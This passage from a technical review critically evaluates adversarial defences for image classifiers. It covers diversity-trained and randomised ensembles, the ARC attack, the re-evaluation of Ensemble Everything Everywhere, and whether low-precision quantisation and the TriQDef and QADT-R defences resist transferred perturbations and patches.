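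Shortening the gradients at the training images helped somewhat, and shortening them throughout a region around each image helped much more. No ensemble in the comparison was trained only for short gradients, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that low cosine similarity between the members' gradients provides most of the white-box protection.

DVERGE, which doesn't penalise gradients, also did much better than GAL. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) points out that DVERGE's training drops the ordinary classification loss in practice, leaving only the part that resembles adversarial training.

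The results for TRS do not look like simple gradient masking. *TRS* also tried APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, which lowered the TRS ensemble's accuracy only from 85.1% to 82.8% on MNIST at a budget of 0.15. An attack with no fixed budget lowered it to 1.4%, as expected if the ensemble's gradients lead to adversarial images. With more iterations, accuracy fell much further for ADP and GAL but held up for DVERGE and TRS. The comparison left out parts of AutoAttack, including the Square Attack. *TRS* also trained and tested the rival ensembles itself, so independent tests would be more convincing.

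The main comparison in *TRS* also lacks an adversarially trained baseline. The adversarially trained ResNet-20 in the table had 45.7% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 (0.031), and 42.4% under a stronger attack. Robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the ResNet-20 should have at least about 42% at 0.02, where the full TRS ensemble had 15.1%. It would probably be more accurate than TRS at 0.01 as well, since linear interpolation between its 76.0% accuracy on clean images and 45.7% at 0.031 gives roughly 66%, compared with 50.5% for TRS. Ensembles trained for diversity usually classify clean images more accurately than an adversarially trained ResNet-20, which may matter more to some users than the difference in robustness.

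### Choosing a member at random

When a defender picks one of a few ensemble members at random, an attacker can compute the average loss over all possible draws exactly and run PGD on it. This avoids the sampling error in EOT, but it can still miss perturbations that a plain attack on one member would find.

For example, take two linear members with perpendicular gradients of length 1, each with a score of 1 in favour of the correct label. With an L2 budget of 1.2, a step along one member's gradient lowers its score to $-0.2$ and leaves the other's at 1, so the attack works half the time. A step along the average gradient lowers both scores to 0.15, so both members still classify the image correctly. But the average logistic loss is higher after the step along the average gradient (0.62) than after the step that works (0.56). PGD on the average loss would therefore measure perfect robustness,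 even with a better optimiser, when the true figure is 50%.

If the gradients of two ensemble members are opposite, they cancel, and PGD may have no direction to follow. The Gradient Alignment Loss rewards this arrangement for a pair of members. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* therefore warns that penalties on gradient similarity can raise measured robustness by misleading the attack.

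In the same paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag propose an alternative attack called ARC. It goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one the defender draws most often, and estimates the smallest change to the image that would fool each. It combines this change with the perturbation found so far and keeps the result only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. ARC therefore selects perturbations by how many draws they fool instead of by the average loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear members that all classify the clean image correctly, ARC always finds an adversarial perturbation if one exists.

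They tested it on boosted adversarial training, a method by Pinot and colleagues. The defender adversarially trains one model and then trains a partner on the images that fool the first model. The partner resists those images well but gets almost every image wrong when the attacker targets it directly. The table gives robust accuracy under L-infinity budgets of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

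| Dataset | Robust model alone, PGD | Robust model alone, ARC | Random pair, averaged PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The 61.1% estimate for CIFAR-10 was too high. The defender drew the robust model about 90% of the time, and ordinary PGD reduces that model's accuracy to 45.7%. Even if the partner classified all of those images correctly, the pair's accuracy would be at most $0.9 \times 45.7 + 0.1 \times 100$, or about 51%. Giving the averaged attack ten random restarts raised the estimate to 63.0%, further above this bound. That fits the toy example, where the perturbation with the highest average loss fools none of the models.

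Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the random pairs are more vulnerable than the robust model alone. This conclusion depends partly on their comparing PGD results for the single model with ARC results for the pair. When ARC attacks both, the pair loses only 1 to 2 points on three of the datasets and gains 3 on SVHN. The large gain seen under averaged PGD disappears on all four.

Weak attacks can also overstate the robustness of ensembles trained for diversity. Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked an ensemble that picks one of three ResNet-20s at random for each prediction. The models were trained with DVERGE on CIFAR-10, and each kept about 87% accuracy on images made to fool another. With perturbations of up to 8/255, averaged PGD reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 43.4%, about the same as for a single adversarially trained model, while the ARC attack reduced it to 14.9%.

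If the attacker could fool only the targeted member, the ensemble would still be right at least about 58% of the time, since the other two would each be right on 87% of the images. Its accuracy under ARC is much lower, so single perturbations must fool two or three members on most images, even though attacks on one member rarely transferred to the others. ARC also lowered the accuracy of random ensembles trained with TRS much more than averaged PGD did.

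*Adversarial Robustness of Randomized Neural Networks via Gradient Diversity Regularization* proposes GradDiv, which applies a diversity penalty to randomized networks. The same warning applies here, because if the penalty works, the gradients from different random draws of the network point in different directions, and their average becomes less useful to an attacker whether or not fewer adversarial images exist. The experiments with ARC did not include GradDiv, so they don't show how robust it is.

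Results from averaged attacks can be more convincing when each part of the system is also attacked separately. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Orthogonal Diversity* (2020) gives one network several output heads and picks a head at random for each input. The paper tests this system with PGD on the average loss of all the heads, which has the weakness just described, and with ordinary PGD on each head separately. Each head alone was almost as robust as the randomised system. The system's robustness is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of averaging, but the random choice appears to add very little.

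Attacking a random ensemble does not always require averaged or repeated sampling. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that plain PGD without EOT worked very well when the members had the same architecture and ordinary training, because its perturbations fooled every member. When the members were more diverse, plain PGD could fail, but AutoAttack remained effective. Accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly below the members' average robust accuracy, which suggests that choosing a member at random gave no extra protection.

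Randomly choosing among separately trained robust models helps only a little under an L2 budget too. With eight ResNet-20s, Dbouk and Shanbhag measured a gain of less than 3 points over a single model. They recommend this kind of ensemble as a baseline for future work. It has no diversity penalty, so comparing against it would show how much such a penalty adds.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

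In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which gets its diversity from within a single network. It relies on different resolutions and layers being hard to fool with the same change, rather than on a penalty for gradient similarity. The defence shrinks the image to several sizes, adds random noise, enlarges the copies and stacks them as one input. Small classifiers attached to several layers of the network each score the classes.

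A rule called CrossMax combines these scores. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. The final score for a class is its third-highest score among the layers, so one or two layers that misclassify the input should not be able to make a wrong label score highest by themselves.

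Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. They also gave an unusual argument that the gradients were sound. They let an attack change a blank image without limit towards a class such as "cat", and the result had visible cat-like features. Robust models often behave this way, and the attack was evidently able to optimise through the defence.

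Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its published code and ran AutoAttack as the defence's inventors had, which gave 61.8% and 47.9%. The 72% came from an unreleased setting with larger models and longer training. Plots of the loss around an image showed why the attack worked poorly. At a small scale, the surface was full of spikes that could trap gradient ascent, but averaging over the random noise revealed a smoother shape. Attacks with a large budget can follow that broad shape, so the recognisable cats they produce do not rule out gradient masking at a budget of 8/255.

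The new attack computed gradients on a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. This is a transfer attack whose surrogate has the same weights as the target and differs only in how it combines scores. It worked better than attacking the real defence directly. As before, each row from PGD downwards adds to the one above.

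| Attack, budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Gradients from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more samples and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues also built a separate attack based on APGD, which left accuracy at 13.8% and 15.9%. Counting an image as fooled if either attack succeeded lowered accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. They used only 100 test images per dataset, but the resulting sampling error of about 3 points is far too small to explain the gap between these results and the original claim. An adversarially trained ResNet-20 keeps over 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, though its clean accuracy is lower.

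These are corrected results. In the first version of the re-evaluation, the attack ran in several stages and measured the budget at each stage from the previous stage's output instead of from the clean image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues published a corrected version. They now save the attacked images and use a separate program to compare each one with the original.

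## Does lower numerical precision misalign gradients?

When a product runs a quantised copy of a public network, an attacker can use the full-precision original as a surrogate. If lower precision changed the direction of the input gradient, the quantised copy would resist such attacks without any diversity training. Several studies report nearly orthogonal gradients across precisions, but low cosine similarity can also result from training the two networks separately or from the difficulty of estimating gradients for a step function.

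### What rounding does to the function

A common rule rounds a number $x$ between 0 and 1 to $n$ bits:

$$Q(x,n) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^n-1)\,x\big)}{2^n-1}$$

With 2 bits, the possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose an attack raises an activation, the output of one unit inside the network, from 0.40 to 0.49. Both values round to 1/3, so the change disappears. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 becomes a jump from 1/3 to 2/3, about 17 times the original change. Rounding can therefore erase a perturbation or amplify it, depending on where the activation starts.

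Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, call the erasing effect quantisation shift. It differs from gradient misalignment because it can stop an attack from transferring even when the two networks' gradients point in exactly the same direction.

There are two ways to produce a low-precision network. Post-training quantisation rounds the numbers in a trained network. Quantisation-aware training applies the rounding during training, which usually keeps more accuracy at low bit-widths but also leads to different weights.

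### The straight-through estimator

Training would stall if it used the exact derivative of $Q$, which is zero almost everywhere, so researchers use the straight-through estimator. It rounds as usual on the forward pass and treats the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1 on the backward pass. For a weight $w$ that the network rounds to $w_b = \pm 1$, with $C$ as the training loss, the estimate is

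$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w} \approx \frac{\partial C}{\partial w_b}\,\mathbf{1}_{|w|\le 1}$$

The last factor is 1 when $w$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and 0 otherwise. Attackers use the same method on activations, where it is a form of BPDA with the identity function as the differentiable approximation.

The estimator is inaccurate for small changes in activation but roughly right for large ones. With 2-bit rounding, raising an activation from 0.40 to 0.45 doesn't change the rounded value, although the estimator predicts a rise of 0.05. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.60 increases the rounded value by 0.33, compared with a predicted 0.20. Raising it from 0 to 1 increases the rounded value by exactly 1, as predicted. An attacker with a reasonable perturbation budget can therefore get a useful direction from the estimator, even though the estimate isn't the true derivative.

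Weight rounding doesn't require an approximate derivative when computing the input gradient, because the weights are constants at that point. Backpropagation therefore gives the exact input gradient of a network with 1-bit weights and full-precision activations. Only activation rounding can hide the gradient, because it is applied to values that depend on the image.

### Hidden gradients

Bernhard and colleagues' direct attacks fit this distinction. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at several precisions and attacked each one with five methods. FGSM, its iterated version and SPSA had an L-infinity budget of about 0.03. SPSA and ZOO estimate the gradient using only queries. SPSA randomly changes all the pixels at once, while ZOO changes one pixel at a time by a tiny amount. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

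| Weights, activations | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Carlini and Wagner | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, 32-bit | 89% | 12% | 7% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1-bit, 32-bit | 88% | 11% | 7% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1-bit, 1-bit | 79% | 66% | 66% | 11% | 16% | 56% |
| 2-bit, 2-bit | 87% | 19% | 6% | 6% | 0% | 83% |
| 4-bit, 4-bit | 88% | 18% | 6% | 5% | 0% | 73% |

Rounding the weights to a single bit gave no protection. Rounding the activations to one bit as well masked the gradients, so the network looked robust to iterated FGSM, but the Carlini and Wagner attack and SPSA still fooled it on most images.

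ZOO's results show how rounding activations can distort an attack's gradient estimates. ZOO estimates each slope from the difference between the scores at two nearby inputs. This difference is zero if no activation crosses a rounding threshold, but if one does, dividing the jump in score by the tiny distance between the inputs gives a huge slope. The 2-bit network kept 83% accuracy under ZOO and 0% under SPSA, which works better on noisy functions.

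Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, found the same problem in networks for microcontrollers. These networks store weights, activations, inputs and outputs as 8-bit or 16-bit integers, so Costa and Pinto estimated gradients on CIFAR-10 from small differences in the output. On average, 88% of the gradient's entries were zero for the 8-bit network, 73% for the 16-bit one and 70% at full precision. The full-precision figure suggests that this way of estimating gradients misses much of the gradient even without rounding.

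Missing entries can make similar gradients look almost orthogonal. Suppose a full-precision network and an 8-bit network had identical true gradients with entries of equal size, and their estimated gradients were missing 70% and 88% of those entries, at unrelated positions. The cosine similarity between the estimates would be about 0.19.

### How far does rounding turn the gradient?

An unpublished calculation estimates how much rounding alone could misalign gradients. It uses a linear model whose weights follow a normal distribution. At $n$ bits, each weight is rounded to the nearest of $2^n$ evenly spaced levels between $-3$ and 3 standard deviations, except that at 1 bit only its sign is kept. The table gives the cosine between the gradients before and after rounding. For a network with 20 such layers and unrelated rounding errors, the overall cosine is roughly the product of the layers'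 cosines.

| Bits per weight | Linear model | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9998 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The calculation leaves out activation rounding, units that switch on or off, and skip connections. Even so, it suggests that rounding a trained network to 8 or 4 bits should barely change the direction of its gradient, while rounding a deep one to 1 or 2 bits could make its gradient nearly orthogonal to the original.

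The measured cosines are much lower at moderate precisions. Bernhard and colleagues found values close to zero between full-precision and quantised CIFAR-10 networks and between different bit-widths, with the fully 1-bit network closest to zero. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026), in *TriQDef*, report the following averages:

| | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
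| 5-bit | – | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | – | – | 0.13 |

The top row hardly changes with the bit-width, which is hard to explain if rounding changes the gradient's direction. Separate training would explain it better, because Bernhard and colleagues trained a new network for each precision, so their cosines combine the effects of rounding and retraining. Gradients from different full-precision networks also have low cosines with one another, about 0.04 for a pair of ImageNet ResNets and 0.14 for a pair of CIFAR-10 networks in earlier experiments. A fair baseline would be the cosine between the gradients of two full-precision networks trained separately with the same architecture and settings.

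*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) compared post-training quantisation with quantisation-aware training under PGD. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy was 3.2% for a full-precision network, 8.3% after post-training quantisation and 52.6% after quantisation-aware training. An adversarially trained network in the same comparison had 74.5% accuracy. That is far higher than usual when PGD attacks such a network directly, so the attack images were probably made on the ordinary full-precision network. If so, they transferred almost perfectly to the network quantised after training, and much less well to the one trained with quantisation.

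An earlier study by the same team found that the accuracy of quantised ResNet-20s collapsed at budgets of 0.03 and above, so it is uncertain how much retraining helps. The near-failure of plain rounding is easier to believe because it fits both the calculation above and the results for 1-bit weights.

### Small perturbations lost in rounding

Bernhard and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between networks of different precision. Of the FGSM images that fooled their full-precision CIFAR-10 network, only 31% also fooled all four fully quantised networks. Of the images made on the fully 1-bit network, 9% fooled the other four networks. They attribute the poor transfer to both gradient misalignment and quantisation shift, but their experiments don't show how much each contributes.

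Costa and Pinto quantised all their microcontroller networks after training. They report nearly orthogonal gradients for CIFAR-10, yet the 16-bit network had almost the same clean accuracy as the full-precision one (88.2% and 88.3%). Rounding to 16 bits should leave the true gradient almost unchanged, so poor gradient estimates are a more likely explanation for the low cosine similarity.

They also transferred images made with DeepFool, an attack that alters an image just enough to change its predicted label. These images reduced the full-precision network's accuracy to 6.6%, the 16-bit network's to 46.1% and the 8-bit network's to 78.4%.

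Lower precision could have undone DeepFool's attack even if the gradients didn't differ. DeepFool changed each pixel value by about 0.001 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring levels in an 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart, and a change of less than half that distance disappears when the network stores the input, so rounding the image alone could have undone much of the attack. Input rounding is 256 times finer at 16 bits and can't explain the result there. But DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so a slight shift of the decision boundary is enough to restore the correct label.

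On a dataset of diseased coffee plants, the same attack transferred much better. It reduced accuracy from 97% to 8.0% on the 16-bit network and 40.6% on the 8-bit one. The average change per pixel was again about 0.001, but the largest changes were 0.04 instead of 0.01, so more of the perturbation could survive rounding. The protection from low precision evidently depends on the attack and the task as well as the bit-width.

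Larger perturbations transferred well on CIFAR-10 too. The Square Attack queried the full-precision network to create images with changes of about 0.01 per pixel. These images lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy from 87.5% to 29.9%, while running the same attack directly on the 8-bit network lowered it only to 82.3%. The attack worked better without access to the target, which is a clear sign of masking. The transfer also shows that the two networks share many adversarial directions, whatever the measured cosine similarity between their gradients.

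This result also weakens Costa and Pinto's conclusion that lower precision moves images further from the decision boundary. They based it partly on the Boundary Attack, which needed an average L2 change of 1.38 on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network and 0.19 at full precision. The Square Attack images had an average L2 change of about 0.65, yet most fooled the 8-bit network. The Boundary Attack may therefore have needed larger changes because it searches poorly when the network's outputs change in steps.

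### Why do adversarial patches survive?

Patches don't have to be subtle, so rounding is less likely to erase them. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) made patches on full-precision networks and tested them on quantised ones. They used LAVAN, which optimises a patch over many images and positions, and the Google Adversarial Patch (GAP), which also allows for rotation and scaling. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for patches of 6 by 6 pixels, as published in *TriQDef*. All the quantised networks had quantisation-aware training.

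| Network | LAVAN, 32-bit | LAVAN, 8-bit | LAVAN, 2-bit | GAP, 32-bit | GAP, 8-bit | GAP, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 73.1% | 84.4% | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 74.2% | 84.7% | 59.6% | 50.3% |
| VGG-19 | 89.0% | 85.6% | 77.2% | 95.8% | 59.7% | 40.7% |
| VGG-16 | 87.2% | 84.7% | 76.7% | 95.7% | 64.2% | 48.9% |

LAVAN patches lost 10 to 13 points between 32 and 2 bits, while GAP patches lost 34 to 55. These results are probably not directly comparable, because the 2024 study gives the same GAP figures for ResNet-56 but describes the attack as targeted at a single label, and targeted attacks usually transfer less well. The two papers also report different results for some networks, including VGG-19 at 2 bits, for which the 2024 study reports 64.2%.

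LAVAN patches lost more of their effectiveness on ImageNet, where their success rate against Inception v3 fell from 89.1% at full precision to 60.1% at 8 bits and 50.7% at 2 bits. Most of the drop came with the step to 8 bits, where rounding is mildest, which again suggests that retraining matters more than the number of bits. But success also fell from 91.8% to 62.1% against an 8-bit Swin-S, a vision transformer that the team quantised after training. Retraining cannot explain that result, so 8-bit rounding may disturb some networks more than the simple calculation suggests.

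Guesmi and colleagues attribute the transfer of patches to better gradient alignment. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of full-precision and quantised networks. For patch attacks, it was 0.284 at 8 bits, 0.130 at 5 bits and, according to the 2025 paper, 0.103 at 2 bits. For PGD, it was 0.079 at 2 bits.

The gap in cosine at 2 bits is too small to explain much. By the first-order formula, an attack with a cosine of 0.103 has about 1.3 times the gain of one with a cosine of 0.079, if the steps are equally long and the gradients equally steep. A pixel attack could make up that difference with a 30% larger budget.

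To first order, a patch's freedom to change pixels without limit doesn't explain the difference either. A 6 by 6 patch covers 108 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values. If each can move by an average of 0.5 in the direction that raises the loss, the total movement is 54. PGD with a budget of 8/255 can change every value by 0.031, for a total of 96. If the gradient is spread evenly over the image and the signs match equally well, the patch raises the loss only about half as much as PGD.

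The patch's advantage must therefore come mainly from effects that the gradient at one image doesn't describe, or from an unusually strong gradient where the patch sits. Changes of 0.5 are larger than the gap between neighbouring values even with 2-bit rounding, so they can cross rounding thresholds that PGD's changes seldom reach. Guesmi and colleagues' maps of the networks' early layers show strong activity at the patch's position at every precision.

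A patch also has to work on many images and in many places, so the attacker can't fit it closely to one image's gradient. Moving a LAVAN patch by 18 pixels in each direction reduced its success on a 2-bit ResNet-56 only from 73.1% to 70.1%. Patches made on a full-precision ResNet-20 fooled a 2-bit VGG-19 70.2% of the time. Networks with different architectures and precisions apparently respond to the same conspicuous patterns, as one would expect if they learned similar features from the same data.

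Weak alignment can also be enough for pixel attacks if the budget is large. When Guesmi and colleagues transferred PGD images from ResNet-56 to ResNet-20, the 2-bit network was the most accurate at moderate budgets, but accuracy at every precision fell sharply as the budget grew. A patch's changes are already large enough to survive rounding, while pixel attacks may need a bigger budget. These cases can't be distinguished by gradient cosines alone, though *TriQDef* argues that measures of shared edges and textures capture more of what makes patches transfer.

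### Switching between precisions

Double-Win Quant (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) tries to use differences in numerical precision as a defence. It builds on the observation that attacks on an adversarially trained network transferred poorly to the same network rounded to another precision. All the versions share one set of weights, so separate training can't explain the poor transfer. Double-Win Quant trains the network at randomly chosen precisions and picks one at random for each input, so the attacker doesn't know which precision the network will use.

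This is a randomised ensemble, so testing it with PGD on the average loss can overstate its robustness. A convincing test would also attack each precision separately or use the ARC attack.

The 2025 study by Guesmi and colleagues tested Double-Win Quant against LAVAN patches on CIFAR-10 at each precision separately. The patches succeeded 87.9% of the time at 32 bits and 76.4% at 2 bits, about as often as on ordinary quantised networks, and averaged 81% across the five precisions tested. If one patch works about equally well at each precision, choosing the precision at random would still leave the attacker with a success rate near 81%. The defence targets pixel perturbations, so its failure against patches is little evidence of how well it resists them.

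### Mixing precisions in an ensemble

Other defences run networks at several precisions on every image. Bernhard and colleagues combined one full-precision and four fully quantised networks into an ensemble that answers only when enough of them agree. On CIFAR-10, where four of the five had to agree, the ensemble answered on 87% of clean images and got 90% of those right. It therefore classified about 78% of all clean images correctly, compared with 89% for the full-precision network alone.

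They then transferred attacks from the full-precision member to the ensemble. The ensemble rejected or correctly classified 60% of the Carlini and Wagner images, but only 44% of those made with iterated FGSM and 41% of those made with SPSA. These results are modest, given that the attacker ignored four of the five members. Bernhard and colleagues say the defence is useless if the attacker knows how the target device implements the network.

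EMPIR (Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan, 2020) is a similar ensemble of full-precision and low-precision networks that combines their predictions by voting. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke it the same year by following the gradient of the members' average prediction, using a differentiable substitute for the rounding. This was enough to find perturbations that fooled most of the members.

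That outcome would be unsurprising even if the members' gradients were badly aligned, because fooling two of three linear members with orthogonal gradients takes a perturbation only 1.41 times as large as fooling one. Low-precision members are also about as easy to fool as full-precision ones once the attack handles rounding properly, so the vote has little individual robustness to amplify.

### Surrogates for unknown precisions

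An attacker without the target's weights can still adapt to its low precision by using a low-precision surrogate, as the cosines in *TriQDef* suggest. The gradient of a 5-bit target had a cosine of 0.05 with that of the full-precision network and 0.25 with that of the 4-bit network. By the first-order formula, switching from the full-precision surrogate to the 4-bit one would make a small L2 step five times as effective, even though the attacker guessed the wrong bit-width.

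Quantization Aware Attack (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea by fine-tuning a quantised surrogate at several bit-widths at once, then using it to attack networks whose precision the attacker doesn't know. Because the surrogate has to work at several precisions, its gradient should depend less on the rounding at any one of them. The approach resembles averaging several surrogates, but the attacker only has to fine-tune one network.

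Quantisation therefore protects a product against transfer mainly when the attacker uses the full-precision original without adjusting for the rounding. An attacker can quantise a surrogate with little work using standard software, and can often infer the likely bit-widths from the target's hardware.

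## Does penalising edge and histogram agreement stop patch transfer?

Adversarial patches made on a full-precision network usually fool its low-precision versions too, even though the cosine similarity between the networks' gradients is only about 0.05. In *TriQDef*, Guesmi and colleagues attribute this transfer to similarities that the cosine does not measure. They report that gradient maps at different precisions have similar local textures and edges in similar places, and they train a network to reduce both kinds of agreement. Their 2024 study had instead attributed the transfer to higher cosines.

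The existing defence against patches is patch-based adversarial training, which adds adversarial patches to the training images. It works less well against kinds of patches that were not in those images. On an 8-bit network trained this way, 8 by 8 LAVAN patches of a kind included in training succeeded 40.6% of the time, while 4-bit patches of the same size, which were not included, succeeded 71.4%. TriQDef is meant to close this gap.

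### One set of weights, five precisions

TriQDef trains a single network that can run at 32, 8, 5, 4 or 2 bits. Every precision uses the same underlying weights, but each has its own quantiser, which sets the scale for rounding weights and activations. Training uses the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding. The deployed network runs at only one precision, so the defence adds no computation at inference.

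Half of the images in each training batch carry a patch. If $P$ is the patch and $M$ is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, the patched image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x\odot(1-M) + P\odot M$$

Guesmi and colleagues draw the patches, which vary in size, position and target label, from a pool they made in advance on the full-precision network.

Sharing weights limits how much the gradients can differ between precisions. In the earlier calculation for 20 linear layers, the gradient after rounding the weights to 8 bits had a cosine of 0.995 with the original. To make the 32-bit and 8-bit gradients differ substantially, training would have to exploit rounding thresholds or the quantisers' separate scales. The paper does not state whether the networks for which it reports low cosines shared weights.

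### Measuring edges and textures

Both penalties start from a two-dimensional map $A$, which may hold a layer's activations or an input gradient. The Sobel operator estimates how quickly the map's values change horizontally and vertically at each point, and the edge strength combines the two:

$$E = \sqrt{(K_x * A)^2 + (K_y * A)^2}, \qquad K_x = \begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_y = K_x^\top$$

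Here $*$ means sliding the small grid of weights over the map. To compare two maps, one can mark the points with the strongest edges in each and calculate Edge IoU, the number of points marked in both maps divided by the number marked in either. If each map has 15 of its 100 points marked and 6 points are marked in both, the Edge IoU is 6/24, or 0.25.

Training can't use a hard threshold because a small change in edge strength usually changes nothing and occasionally flips a point. TriQDef replaces the threshold with a steep sigmoid $\sigma$:

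$$S = \sigma\big(100\,(E - \tau)\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the 85th percentile of edge strength, so that about 15% of points score above one half. It then compares two soft maps with

$$\text{SoftDice}(S_1, S_2) = \frac{2\sum S_1 S_2}{\sum S_1 + \sum S_2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. For two hard maps, this equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, or 0.4 in the example.

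The texture measure is a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides the map into small cells and adds up the edge strength in each cell by direction, often in nine ranges of angle. It then normalises the histograms in groups of neighbouring cells and joins them into one vector. TriQDef uses cells of 4 by 4 points and groups of 2 by 2 cells. The HOG cosine between two maps is the cosine between their vectors. During training, a smooth version of the histogram lets gradients pass through it.

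### The two penalties

The feature penalty compares the activations $f_b^{(l)}$ of layer $l$ at every pair of precisions $b$ and $b'$, using patched images:

$$L_{\text{feat}} = \sum_l\sum_{b\ne b'}\Big[\alpha\,\text{SoftDice}\big(S(f_b^{(l)}), S(f_{b'}^{(l)})\big) + \beta\cos\big(H(f_b^{(l)}), H(f_{b'}^{(l)})\big)\Big]$$

$S(\cdot)$ now stands for the whole calculation from map to soft edges, and $H(\cdot)$ is the smooth HOG vector. The penalty applies only to early and middle layers, so it does not discourage agreement in later layers about what the image shows.

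The gradient penalty compares the input gradients $g_b$ in the same way:

$$L_{\text{grad}} = \sum_{b\ne b'}\Big[\alpha\,\text{SoftDice}\big(E(g_b), E(g_{b'})\big) + \beta\cos\big(H(g_b), H(g_{b'})\big)\Big]$$

The stated weights are $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$. With $L_{\text{clean}}$ and $L_{\text{patch}}$ as the average classification losses on clean and patched images, the total loss is

$$L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{patch}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{feat}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{grad}}$$

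The published gradient formula applies SoftDice to the raw edge strengths, without the sigmoid. Halving every gradient would then halve the SoftDice term even if the edges stayed in the same places, so the network could lower the penalty by shortening its gradients. Short gradients can protect a network by themselves, as they did in *TRS*.

Adding the sigmoid would create a different problem if the gradients are small. When all the edge strengths are below 0.001, the sigmoid gives every point a value between 0.47 and 0.53, so SoftDice is about 0.5 for any pair of maps. The formulas don't rescale the gradients first, although the code may do so.

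At low precision, the penalty also acts on straight-through estimates of the gradient. It could make two networks' estimates differ without making the networks respond differently to a patch, in which case it would only mask the gradients.

Guesmi and colleagues found that training was unstable when they included very low precisions from the start, so they begin with high precisions such as 32 and 8 bits, then gradually add 5, 4 and 2 bits. Before adding each one, they run a few held-out images through the network at that precision to set the quantiser's scales.

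### QADT-R's random gradients

The same team's earlier defence, QADT-R, also aims to make gradients inconsistent between precisions, but it contains no measure of similarity. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi and colleagues describe three changes to training:

- They optimise patches on quantised networks and round both the image and the patch to the current precision.
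- They choose the precision at random for each training step.
- On half of the steps, they alter the gradient that they use for training.

For a training gradient $\nabla L_b$ at precision $b$, the alteration is

$$\widetilde{\nabla L_b} = \nabla L_b + a\left(\frac{\nabla L_b}{\|\nabla L_b\|} + \epsilon + \gamma\xi\right)$$

with $a = 0.1$, a tiny constant $\epsilon$, and random noise $\xi$ scaled by $\gamma$. The term next to $\epsilon$ points the same way as the original gradient and only makes it longer. The noise changes the direction, but it has no preference for directions that separate one precision from another. It also stops when training ends, so an attacker who has the finished network can compute its gradients without that noise.

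TriQDef's penalties are a more direct way to decorrelate gradients, but QADT-R protects better in the published results. Unfamiliar LAVAN patches succeeded 21.0% of the time on QADT-R's 2-bit CIFAR-10 network, compared with 27.3% for TriQDef. The two papers report largely the same figures for competing defences, but *TriQDef* does not mention QADT-R.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

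Guesmi and colleagues base their explanation on these measurements of gradients at different precisions:

| Precisions compared | Cosine | Edge IoU | HOG cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and 5-bit | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Full and 4-bit | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Full and 2-bit | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 5-bit and 4-bit | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 5-bit and 2-bit | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 4-bit and 2-bit | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

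The paper interprets the HOG cosines as strong agreement and the Edge IoUs as moderate agreement. But the three measures have different chance levels, and the paper gives no random baseline for any of them. The chance level for the ordinary cosine is close to zero, so even 0.05 is above it.

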